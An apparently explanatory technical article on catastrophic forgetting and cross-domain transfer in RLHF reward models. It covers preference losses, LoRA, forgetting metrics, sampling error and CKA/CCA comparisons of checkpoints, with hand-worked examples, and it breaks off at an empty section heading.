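# Catastrophic forgetting and cross-domain transfer in reward models trained on preference data

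## Reward models, preference datasets, and how forgetting is measured

A reward model is a language model that outputs a numerical score for how good a response to a prompt is, instead of text. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chatbots in which one language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model towards higher-scoring responses. Developers train the reward model on preference data, which consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a person or another AI system preferred.

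Preference data come in many separate datasets. A developer may train a reward model on one dataset and then on another, or train it on one and apply it to quite different kinds of prompts. Each round of training changes the model's weights and therefore its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes from the text. Accuracy on other datasets can rise or fall as a result. A steep fall in accuracy on material that a network had already learned is called catastrophic forgetting. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) traces its discovery to two papers from 1989 and 1990.

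Comparing a model's activations before and after training requires only text, not the labelled preferences needed to measure its accuracy. It would therefore be useful to know whether the size of the change in activations predicts the loss of accuracy. The answer depends on what a reward model computes and on what counts as a loss of accuracy.

### From a language model to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for each token at each layer. To write text, it multiplies the last layer's activation by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a probability for every possible next token. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues removed this matrix and trained the rest of the network to output one number.

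What replaces the matrix is the reward head, usually a single vector of weights, w, with as many entries as the activation h. The score of response y to prompt x is their product:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) omits the constant b from the formula, while *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, includes it. The constant does not affect which of two responses scores higher.

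The activation h comes only from the last token of the text, often a special end marker, which is called the scored token. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at any token depends on that token and the ones before it, and only the last one can depend on the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a standard recipe in which training and scoring both discard the outputs at all other tokens. Apart from the constant, further training can thus alter a score only by changing w or by changing h at the scored token.

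### The loss, worked on one pair

Training needs a rule that turns two scores into a predicted preference. The usual rule comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose 1952 model of paired comparisons gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and divides the fraction through by its numerator. This leaves

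P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where m, the margin, is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The training then looks for the weights under which the observed labels are most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(m)

over all pairs in the dataset.

In this invented example, activations have three entries instead of the usual thousands, and the reward head is w = (0.5, −1, 2). The preferred response has the activation (1.0, 0.2, 0.6) and the rejected one has (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). Their scores are 0.5 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.5 and 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.7. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability that the preferred response wins is 0.69, and the loss is 0.371.

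The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)), here −0.31. A training step on the head alone, with a learning rate of 0.5, adds 0.5 × 0.31 times the difference between the two activations to w. The head becomes (0.562, −1.031, 2.031), the margin grows to 0.84 and the loss drops to 0.36. When the layers below the head train as well, the internal changes come from the same slope also moving the preferred response's activation in the direction of w and the rejected response's activation the opposite way.

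| Margin | Predicted probability | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.171 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

Training changes the weights most for pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order, and very little for those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening margins that are already positive.

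Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing in this table. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores before reinforcement learning so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. A response that scores 1.5 under one checkpoint (a saved state of the model during or after training) and 0.9 under a later one has not necessarily fallen relative to other responses. Margins avoid this problem because a shift applied to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

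### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and frozen models

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. *CRISP* adds a randomly initialised head to each of two language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trains the head and network together for two passes over the data.

Many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, because it needs far less memory. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds a trainable correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 LoRA correction adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained all their reward models with rank-16 LoRA in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. The reward head is small and has no pretrained values worth keeping, so studies usually train it fully even when they use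 LoRA for the rest of the model, as in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026).

LoRA does not guarantee small internal change. The rank limits how many independent directions a matrix can change in, but not how far it moves along them. Learning rates also tend to be higher with LoRA. Le and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten to twenty times the rates in *CRISP*.

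Some reward models train only a small head on top of a frozen language model. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, uses a two-layer head with about a million parameters on a frozen one-billion-parameter model. If such a head were trained on a second dataset, the measured change in the activations that feed it would be exactly zero. Accuracy on the first dataset could still fall, because the training overwrites the head's earlier weights. Any link between internal change and lost accuracy has to hold despite such cases.

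### What a preference dataset contains

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong.

The prompts in a preference dataset may be questions from real users, exercises written by paid labellers, or requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The responses come from particular language models, each with its own typical length and format. Labellers may compare two responses on a scale, such as eight steps from strongly preferring the first to strongly preferring the second, and developers usually reduce the result to a binary label. Other datasets start from ratings of single responses, and developers pair the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. For mathematics or tasks with checkable instructions,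 a program can supply the label. Labellers' biases also end up in the data, including preferences for long answers, agreement with the user and certain kinds of formatting.

Preference labels depend heavily on the written instructions given to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For a request that could lead to harm, the training rule may favour a detailed answer and the evaluation rule a refusal. Two datasets built on such different rules can label the same pair of responses in opposite ways, and a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot match both labels. When accuracy falls after a change of dataset, the cause may therefore be conflicting labels rather than a loss of ability.

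Most comparisons involve several of these differences at once. Le and colleagues tested reward models across six datasets and state that prompts, response styles, annotation methods and labelling policies all varied together, so their results do not isolate the effect of any one of them.

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is well below 100% because people disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, two training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If labellers judge independently, even an ideal model could match a single labeller's choices on at most about 84% of pairs. An accuracy of 75% is then closer to the maximum than it looks, and a loss of 7 points is a larger share of the possible gain over guessing than it would be on a test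 with clean labels.

### Forgetting and the transfer gap

Forgetting is the fall in a model's accuracy on a dataset between a checkpoint that had learned it and a later checkpoint of the same model. The transfer gap compares two different models. It is the accuracy on a target dataset of a model trained on that dataset, minus the accuracy there of a model trained only on another one, the source. An invented example with datasets A and B shows the difference:

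| Training | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 75% | 63% |
| A, then B | 68% | 74% |
| B only | 66% | 73% |

The model trained on A and then B fell from 75% to 68% accuracy on A, so it forgot 7 points. The model trained only on B scores 66% on A, 9 points below the model trained on A. This difference is a transfer gap, not forgetting, even if the model's activations have moved far from those of the pretrained language model it started from. The pretrained model had no reward head and had learned no preference dataset, so it had no accuracy on A to lose.

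Training on B may have damaged something in the pretrained network that would have helped with A. The transfer gap doesn't measure such damage. Testing for it would require training two linear probes (simple classifiers on frozen activations) on A's labels, one using activations from before the training on B and the other using activations from after, and comparing the results.

Le and colleagues measured the transfer gap directly and found that, averaged over their pairs of source and target datasets, models trained on the source's own labels scored 5.22 points below models trained on the target. They distinguish this setting from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence and the aim is to preserve performance on earlier ones. The gap also depends on how good the target-trained model is, so more training data for the target would widen it even if the source-trained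 model stayed the same.

The two quantities can help to interpret each other. Hess and colleagues, working with image classifiers, trained one network on a sequence of tasks and another on the same sequence with one task left out. The second network cannot forget anything specific to the missing task, so any advantage the first still has on that task is what it has retained. In their experiments, which used linear probes, this advantage shrank almost to nothing for every task. In the invented table, training on A gave 9 points that training on B alone does not give, and only 2 of them are left after the training on B.

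Hess and colleagues also propose relative forgetting, which divides the drop in accuracy by the accuracy gained while learning the task. If the model scored 50% on A before any training, it gained 25 points and then lost 7, or 28% of the gain. The same 7 points are 78% of the 9-point advantage over a model that was never trained on A's data. Both figures are correct, but forgetting can look mild or severe depending on which one a paper reports.

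With more than two datasets there is a choice of starting point. The standard measure comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. It takes the best accuracy that any earlier checkpoint reached on a dataset and subtracts the current accuracy:

forgetting = (best earlier accuracy) − (current accuracy)

In their example, a model's accuracy on its first task is 0.7 after learning that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of three further tasks. The measure gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older definition starts from the accuracy immediately after the first task, so it gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and does not count the improvement in between. A negative value means that later training helped, an effect known as positive backward transfer.

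Papers calculate forgetting differently enough to cause confusion. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the best score from the final score, so forgetting is negative. It includes the final checkpoint when choosing the best score, so an improvement can never show up as more than zero. It also averages over all tasks, including the last, where the loss is zero by definition. For the invented table, the formula of Chaudhry and colleagues gives 7 points and that of Lai and colleagues gives −3.5.

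### Pairs that flip

A fall in accuracy from 75% to 68% is a net change. On 1,000 test pairs, it could mean that 70 went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or that 170 went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. The second case would be a much larger change in the model's preferences.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the two kinds of flip separately. They did this for nearly 30 pairs of language models on multiple-choice tests, and the method carries over to reward models if one treats each preference pair as a question with two options. Some flips are only luck. Two classifiers that guess at random and independently on two-option questions will show 25% of items going from right to wrong, with no knowledge involved at any point. The proposed correction assumes that a model either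 has the answer or guesses uniformly, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. With k options, the share of items expected to flip from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

and the expected share in the other direction is the same. For two options and accuracies of 75% and 68%, this comes to 0.25 × 0.32 = 8%. In the case with 170 and 100 flips, the corrected forgetting is 17 − 8 = 9% and the corrected improvement is 10 − 8 = 2%.

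The correction fails in the case with 70 flips and none in return. Subtracting 8% from 7% gives a negative number, which the method sets to zero, so a real loss of 7 points disappears. The method assumes that the two checkpoints are independent, but checkpoints of one reward model share most of what they have learned. A reward model that lacks a good basis for a choice may also consistently favour the longer response, for example, instead of choosing at random, and so make the same error before and after. Chance flips are then rarer than the formula predicts, and the correction subtracts too much. For reward models, it is safer to report the raw counts in both directions, with the corrected figure as a supplement.

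### Shrinking margins

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. Suppose three pairs have margins of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4 before further training, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after it. All three are still ordered correctly, so accuracy stays at 100%, but the average loss almost doubles, from 0.28 to 0.55. The model now separates the responses much less clearly, and a little more training of the same kind could flip all three pairs. Measuring only accuracy would show no forgetting until the pairs flipped, and the drop would then look sudden.

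*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tracks the margin of each preference pair before and after a second stage of preference training. It studies language models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies preference pairs to the text-writing model itself rather than to a reward model, and its margin is the difference in average token probability between the two responses. The approach also works for reward-model scores, but margins change when the scores are rescaled, though not when all scores shift by the same amount. If training halves every entry of the reward head, all margins halve and every ranking stays the same. Dividing margins by the spread of the model's scores before comparing two checkpoints removes this effect, though it also hides any real drop in the model's confidence.

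### Sampling error

Accuracy on a test set has sampling error, which matters here because many of the differences at issue are only a few points. One test set in Le and colleagues' study has 915 pairs. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on that many pairs is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 915), or 1.43 points, and the 95% interval is about ±2.8 points (1.96 standard errors). An accuracy of 77% on the same number of pairs would lie well inside that interval.

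The interval for the difference between two checkpoints depends on whether both score the same pairs. If the 75% and the 68% came from separate test sets of 915 pairs each, the interval for the 7-point difference would be ±4.1 points. If both checkpoints score the same 915 pairs, only the flips, the pairs on which they disagree, contribute to the error. The interval is then ±1.7 points if 7% of pairs flip in one direction and none in the other, and ±3.3 points if 17% flip in one direction and 10% in the other. Readers cannot calculate this narrower interval from the two accuracies alone, which is another reason to publish the flips.

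All of these figures are calculated as if test pairs were independent, but often they are not. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and found that comparisons from the same labelling task were highly correlated. Such a test set holds less information than the same number of independent pairs. Computing the interval by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs accounts for this correlation.

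The standard forgetting measure is biased upward because it uses the best of several noisy accuracies, which tends to lie above the true best. The measure is therefore slightly positive on average even for a model whose real accuracy never changed. Training also adds some randomness through the order of the data and the initial values of the head. Le and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, and on the helpfulness datasets the standard deviations between runs stayed below one point. This variation is in addition to the sampling error and cannot be estimated from a single training run per condition.

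## How CKA and CCA compare a model before and after fine-tuning

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) both reduce the comparison of two checkpoints to one number per layer. The number normally lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the measure finds no difference. The procedure is the same for both:

1. Choose n texts, for example the prompts and responses of a test set.
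2. Run the earlier and the later checkpoint on exactly the same texts.
3. At one layer, record one activation per text from each checkpoint. Stack the earlier checkpoint's activations into a matrix X and the later checkpoint's into a matrix Y, with one row per text and one column for each of the p dimensions.
4. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from that column.
5. Compute the score from X and Y.
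6. Repeat for the other layers.

Centring removes any vector that training added equally to every activation. At the last layer, such a shift would add the same amount to every reward score, so it would not change the margins.

An invented example with four responses and two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Labellers preferred response a to b for one prompt, and c to d for another.

| Response | Earlier activation | Later activation | Earlier, centred | Later, centred |
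|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (preferred) | (5, 3) | (6, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| b (rejected) | (5, 1) | (6, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| c (preferred) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| d (rejected) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) |

In the earlier checkpoint, the left-hand coordinate (the prompt coordinate) separates the two prompts, and the right-hand coordinate (the quality coordinate) separates preferred from rejected responses. Training only shifted the prompt coordinate, but it reversed the quality coordinate for c and d.

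### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. The usual version is linear CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of a column of Y with a column of X, so the numerator is large when dimensions of the two checkpoints vary together across the texts.

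In the example, the prompt column is (2, 2, −2, −2) in both checkpoints, and its dot product with itself is 16. The quality column is (1, −1, 1, −1) before training and (1, −1, −1, 1) after it. These two columns are orthogonal to each other and to the prompt column, so the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 16, and the numerator is 16² = 256. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 16 and 4, so its norm is √(256 + 16) = √272. YᵀY has the same norm, so the score is 256 / 272 = 0.94. Without centring, the score would be 0.98 because the large average activation would count as similarity.

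Some later papers print the formula incorrectly. For example, *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) squares both norms in the denominator. In the example, that version would give a checkpoint compared with itself a score of 1/272, or about 0.004, and the score would change if the activations were scaled up or down. Checking that identical activations score exactly 1 catches this error in code.

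Comparing texts instead of dimensions gives the same number. XXᵀ is an n by n table of dot products between the activations of every two texts, so it shows which texts have similar activations in that checkpoint. In the example, a and b have a dot product of 3 in both checkpoints, while the dot product of a and c goes from −3 to −5. Multiplying the two checkpoints' tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives 256 again. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables when each is written out as one long vector, so it compares the two checkpoints' patterns of similarity. Other similarity functions can replace the dot product, but Kornblith and colleagues found that a common alternative, the radial basis function, gave similar results in most of their experiments.

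### CCA in steps

CCA instead measures how well a weighted sum of one checkpoint's dimensions can match a weighted sum of the other's. With weights u for X and v for Y, Xu and Yv are two lists of n numbers, one per text. CCA chooses the u and v that maximize the correlation between the lists, and this maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the pair of weighted sums with the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with the sums already found, and repeats this step until it has p correlations.

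CCA can be computed without a search. X can be written as Q_X R_X, where the columns of Q_X have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the same space as the columns of X. Y can be written as Q_Y R_Y in the same way. Any weighted sum of X's columns is also a weighted sum of Q_X's columns, Q_X u, and it has length 1 if u does. The same is true of Y and Q_Y v. The correlation of two centred lists of length 1 is their dot product, here uᵀQ_XᵀQ_Yv. Its largest value over all u and v of length 1 is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y, and the remaining singular values are the remaining canonical correlations.

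Researchers then summarise the p correlations by their mean or by the mean of their squares. In the example, the prompt coordinate gives a correlation of 1 and the quality coordinate a correlation of 0, so both summaries are 0.50. CKA gives 0.94 because it weights each direction by its variance, and the prompt coordinate has four times the variance of the quality coordinate, whereas CCA weights the two equally. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for checkpoints of equal width, the mean squared correlation equals linear CKA computed on Q_X and Q_Y instead of X and Y.

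Equal weighting has a drawback. A layer with thousands of dimensions has many directions that barely vary, and noise in these counts as much as change in the main ones. Two variants address this:

- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues in 2017, first reduces each matrix to its principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and keeps only enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, typically 99%. CCA then runs on what is left. In the example, the prompt coordinate holds 80% of the variance. A 99% threshold keeps both coordinates and gives 0.50, whereas a 75% threshold drops the quality coordinate and gives 1.00.
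- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. The weight of a canonical direction is the sum of the absolute dot products between its list of n numbers, scaled to length 1, and each column of X. These weights are 4 and 2 in the example, so the score is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 0.67. Because the weights come from only one of the two checkpoints, exchanging X and Y can change the result.

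### What each measure ignores

The linear CKA score stays the same if all activations of one checkpoint are rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled, none of which alters the relative distances between texts. The CCA score also stays the same under any other invertible linear map, meaning any mixing and stretching of the dimensions that another linear map could undo. Doubling the quality coordinate in both checkpoints of the example lowers CKA from 0.94 to 0.50, but the CCA score stays at 0.50.

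The argument for CCA's broader tolerance is that the next layer's weights can compensate for a stretch, so it need not affect what a network computes. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to end up with similar large components. A measure that ignores scale cannot distinguish networks that agree only in their large components from networks that agree only in their tiny ones.

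| Measure | Score in the example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.94 | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| CCA (mean) | 0.50 | Every invertible linear map |
| SVCCA (99% threshold) | 0.50 | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; other invertible maps only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | 0.67 | Uniform scaling, but in general not rotation |

None of these scores shows whether a change helped or hurt the model. *Probing Representation Forgetting* points this out for CKA and instead uses linear probes to measure whether later training helped or hurt on an earlier task. Rotating the activations also leaves the score unchanged, but it does affect a reward head that stays fixed.

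Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers from different random starting weights and used each measure to find, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another. Linear CKA matched corresponding layers 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for the mean CCA correlation. This result does not carry over to transformers, the type of network that reward models use, though it is often the reason for preferring CKA. In a second test, on transformers trained to translate, all the measures did far better than chance. At the point where each sublayer's output is added to the running total, the mean squared CCA correlation matched the right layer 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. That test used 75,804 tokens, many more inputs than a layer has dimensions. Studies of reward models often use far fewer inputs, and CCA then becomes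 very unreliable.

### Neighbours and angles

CKNNA is one of two simpler measures sometimes used alongside CKA and CCA. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes it as CKA computed only over pairs of texts that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both checkpoints. With a large enough k, every pair counts and the score is essentially ordinary CKA. With k = 1, the example scores 1.00 because a and b remain nearest neighbours, as do c and d, and the dot products within each pair have not changed. A small k could miss many changes in a preference dataset, because a response's nearest neighbour may often be the other response to the same prompt.

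The angle between a text's activations before and after training is a more direct measure of change. Its cosine is the dot product of the two activations divided by the product of their lengths. The angle is meaningful only between checkpoints of the same model, because their dimensions correspond. If training rotated every activation by 90 degrees in the same way, the angle would be 90 degrees for every text, but CKA and CCA would both stay at 1. In the example, without centring, the activation of a turns by 13 degrees and that of c by 72. The activation of d only doubles in length, from (1, 1) to (2, 2), so its angle is 0.

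### Sample size

CCA can't measure how much fine-tuning changed the 8B Llama model in Le and colleagues' study using only the smallest test set. That set has 915 pairs, or 1,830 responses, and each of the model's activations has 4,096 entries. A weighted sum of 4,096 columns has 4,096 adjustable weights, which is enough to reproduce any list of 1,830 numbers exactly, provided the responses' activations are linearly independent. Every canonical correlation between the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning would therefore be 1, as it would be for two sets of random numbers of the same size.

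Kornblith and colleagues prove that every similarity measure that stays the same under all invertible linear maps gives the same score for any full-rank activations when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are texts.

CCA needs many more texts than activation dimensions to keep chance correlations low. For unrelated random activations with p dimensions and n texts, the mean squared canonical correlation is on average p / (n − 1). Le and colleagues' three helpfulness test sets together contain 4,975 pairs, or 9,950 responses, which would still give 0.41 by chance with 4,096 dimensions. Lowering this to 0.1 takes about 41,000 texts. With 8,192 texts or fewer, at least one canonical correlation is exactly 1 whatever the activations are, because two 4,096-dimensional subspaces must overlap in a space that small.

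The standard remedy is to reduce the dimension first. With 50 principal components and 1,830 responses, the chance level is 0.03. But principal components are the directions in which activations vary most, and the reward head may not depend on them. In the example, dropping one component removed the coordinate that had changed. A fixed variance threshold also keeps different numbers of components at different layers, so the chance level varies too. Another remedy is to fit the CCA weights on half of the texts and measure the correlations on the other half, where a spurious fit does not produce high correlations.

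Le and colleagues report CCA distances between their fine-tuned models and the pretrained one, but don't state how many texts or which variant of CCA they used. They presumably reduced the dimension or used more than one token per response, because the distances differ between models. Either choice would affect how large the distances are.

### The bias of CKA and its correction

CKA remains usable when there are more dimensions than texts, but it is too high when there are few texts. Every text has a positive dot product with itself in both checkpoints, so the diagonals of the two similarity tables raise CKA even if the checkpoints have nothing in common. In the example, the diagonals contribute 100 of the 256 in the numerator.

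The size of the bias depends on the effective number of dimensions, d, which is the squared sum of the variances along all principal components divided by the sum of the squared variances. If all 4,096 dimensions vary equally, d is 4,096, and if a single direction dominates, d is close to 1. For unrelated random activations with the same d, CKA is about d / (n + d), where n is the number of responses. With 1,830 responses, that is 0.69 for d = 4,096 and 0.03 for d = 50. CKA is also too high for imperfectly related activations. For d = 100, a true value of 0.5 would appear as roughly 0.67 with 200 responses and 0.53 with 1,830.

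The bias therefore makes fine-tuning appear to have changed the model less than it did, especially on smaller test sets. A study that computes CKA on 915 pairs from one dataset and 2,332 from another should draw equal numbers from both or correct the bias. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the same problem in comparisons between brain recordings and artificial networks.

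For the correction, Kornblith and colleagues point to an unbiased estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2007. It sets the diagonals of both similarity tables to zero and adjusts for the centring. Call the tables K and L, and let S be the sum of the products of their matching entries, T_K and T_L the totals of all entries in each, and R the sum, over all texts, of the text's row total in K times its row total in L. Apart from a constant factor that cancels later, the estimator is

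U(K, L) = S + T_K · T_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2R / (n − 2)

and the corrected score is U(K, L) / √(U(K, K) · U(L, L)).

In the example, S is 156, both totals are −20 and R is 100, so U(K, L) = 156 + 66.7 − 100 = 122.7. Comparing either table with itself gives 138.7. The corrected CKA is therefore 122.7 / 138.7 = 0.88, compared with 0.94 before the correction. The formula needs at least four texts. Its scores for unrelated activations scatter around zero, so they can be slightly negative.

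### Tokens, responses and texts in a reward model

The activation at the scored token is the obvious choice for a reward model because the reward head uses only that activation. Averaging the activations of all tokens in the response instead shows whether the model processes the text differently in general, but it can hide a change at the scored token. Preferred responses in HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets, average 389 tokens according to Le and colleagues, so averaging would shrink a change confined to the scored token to about 1/389 of its size. In Anthropic Helpful, where preferred responses average 56 tokens, it would shrink the change to about 1/56. The same internal change could therefore look about seven times smaller in HelpSteer3 than in Anthropic Helpful.

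Treating each token as a separate input helps CCA by providing far more inputs. But tokens within one response are closely related, so 700,000 tokens from 1,830 responses hold much less information than 700,000 independent texts. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole prompts, as with pairwise accuracy.

The choice of reference checkpoint matters most at the scored token, where a comparison with the pretrained model includes the changes needed to learn any preferences at all. The reward model saved after training on the earlier dataset is a better reference for measuring forgetting.

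CKA and CCA can be computed on the preferred responses, the rejected responses, or both. Using only one kind shows how the model's representation of good or bad answers has changed, but not how the model separates the two. Using both doubles the number of inputs, but much of the variance is then likely to come from differences between prompts, such as topic and language, which cancel in the margin. This happens in the example, where nearly all of the 0.94 score comes from the prompt coordinate.

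Subtracting the rejected response's activation from the preferred one's removes what the two responses share. In the example, the differences are (0, 2) for both pairs before training, and (0, 2) and (0, −2) after it. The usual centring is harmful here because it subtracts the average difference, which is the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses across the whole dataset and the one a reward head would most naturally use. It would turn both differences from before training into zeros, leaving nothing to compare. Without centring, CKA on the differences is 0, compared with 0.94 on the pooled responses. Subtracting each pair's own average from its two responses and then pooling them gives exactly the same score as uncentred differences. Kornblith and colleagues ran a related check on image classifiers, computing CKA separately within each class of images, and got values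 similar to those for all images together. Whether CKA within prompts is also similar to CKA on the pooled responses would need to be checked for each reward model.

The texts can come from the source dataset, the target dataset or neither. Source texts show how far training moved the model on material like its training data. Target texts are the natural choice for explaining accuracy on the target dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues, who studied models that generate text, used random Wikipedia paragraphs so that the texts would be unrelated to the training tasks. This gives a common basis for comparing models trained on different datasets. But a Wikipedia paragraph has no prompt and no competing response, so the similarity score can be high even if the reward model handles preference pairs very differently after training.

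### Comparing layers

Goerttler and Obermayer (2024), in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations*, argue that researchers should not compare similarity to the starting model across layers or interpret the raw values directly. If they are right, the layer with the lowest CKA score is not necessarily the one that training changed most.

One reason is that each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so an altered activation at layer 5 feeds into every later layer. The score at layer 20 reflects all weight changes from layer 1 to layer 20, and it can be low even if layer 20's own weights never changed.

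Layers also differ in how their variance is distributed. If the prompt coordinate in the example were twice as large, the same reversal of the quality coordinate would give a CKA of 0.996 instead of 0.94. A layer with one dominant direction can therefore seem stable under a change that would clearly lower CKA in another layer. The small-sample bias also varies between layers, because d depends on how the variance is distributed. Results also depend on where within a layer the activations are taken. In Kornblith and colleagues' translation models, linear CKA identified the corresponding sublayer 95.6% of the time at one point in the sublayer and 73.6% at another.

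Goerttler and Obermayer propose comparing each score with scores from similar training problems, which they create by randomising the dataset in steps from fully original to fully random. For a reward model, this could mean swapping the preferred and rejected labels in a growing share of pairs, up to 50%, where the labels contain no information. If a layer's CKA is 0.90 after training on real labels and 0.90 after training on random ones, the drop from 1 shows only that training took place. Comparing these runs at the same layer avoids the problem of comparing different layers. Goerttler and Obermayer also found that the amount of change depends on the size and structure of the training data, so the randomised datasets should be the same size as the original.

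CKA scores alone cannot establish which layers cause a loss in accuracy, and changing the weights directly gives stronger evidence. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on two tasks in sequence and found with CKA that the layers nearest the output changed most during the second task. They then reset blocks of layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the layers nearest the output, excluding the output head, recovered much more first-task accuracy than resetting the same number of layers nearest the input. This identifies the later layers as the main site of the loss in those networks.

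## What preference fine-tuning changes inside a reward model

For each pair, preference training pushes the preferred response's activation at the scored token along the reward head w, and the rejected response's activation in the opposite direction. The push is proportional to 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin. If w stays fixed, movement perpendicular to it does not affect the scores.

The network cannot move the two activations independently, because the same weights compute both. If two responses are nearly identical, a weight change that raises one score raises the other by almost as much, and the two contributions to the gradient largely cancel. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, express this as a bound on the size of the gradient for one pair:

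size of gradient ≤ (1 − σ(m)) · k · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The first factor is the prediction error, and ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is the distance between the final activations of the preferred and the rejected response. The relation is exact for the head's weights, with k = 1. For the layers below, it is an upper bound and assumes that a change in the weights has similar effects on responses with similar activations.

The invented head from the loss example, (0.5, −1, 2), shows how much the distance between activations can affect the head gradient. Suppose the preferred and rejected activations differ by (0.4, −0.2, 0.2) in one pair and by (4.4, −0.2, −0.8) in another. Both pairs have a margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.371, but the distances are 0.49 and 4.48, so the head gradient is about nine times as large for the second pair.

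Xie and colleagues grouped real preference pairs by prediction error and found that, within each group, the gradient grew with the distance. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. A correct and an incorrect solution may differ in a single step, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer have little text in common. They then weighted each pair in inverse proportion to its distance and trained reward models with 2 and 3 billion parameters on 80,000 pairs. Performance generally improved, with gains of more than 5% on reasoning.

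A preference dataset whose pairs contain very different responses does not necessarily change a model more than one whose pairs contain similar responses. Most studies use a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size and so cancels most of an overall difference in gradient scale between datasets. How much the responses differ matters more within a mixed dataset, where the pairs with the most different responses have the most influence on the direction of the updates.

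### Distortion by a new head

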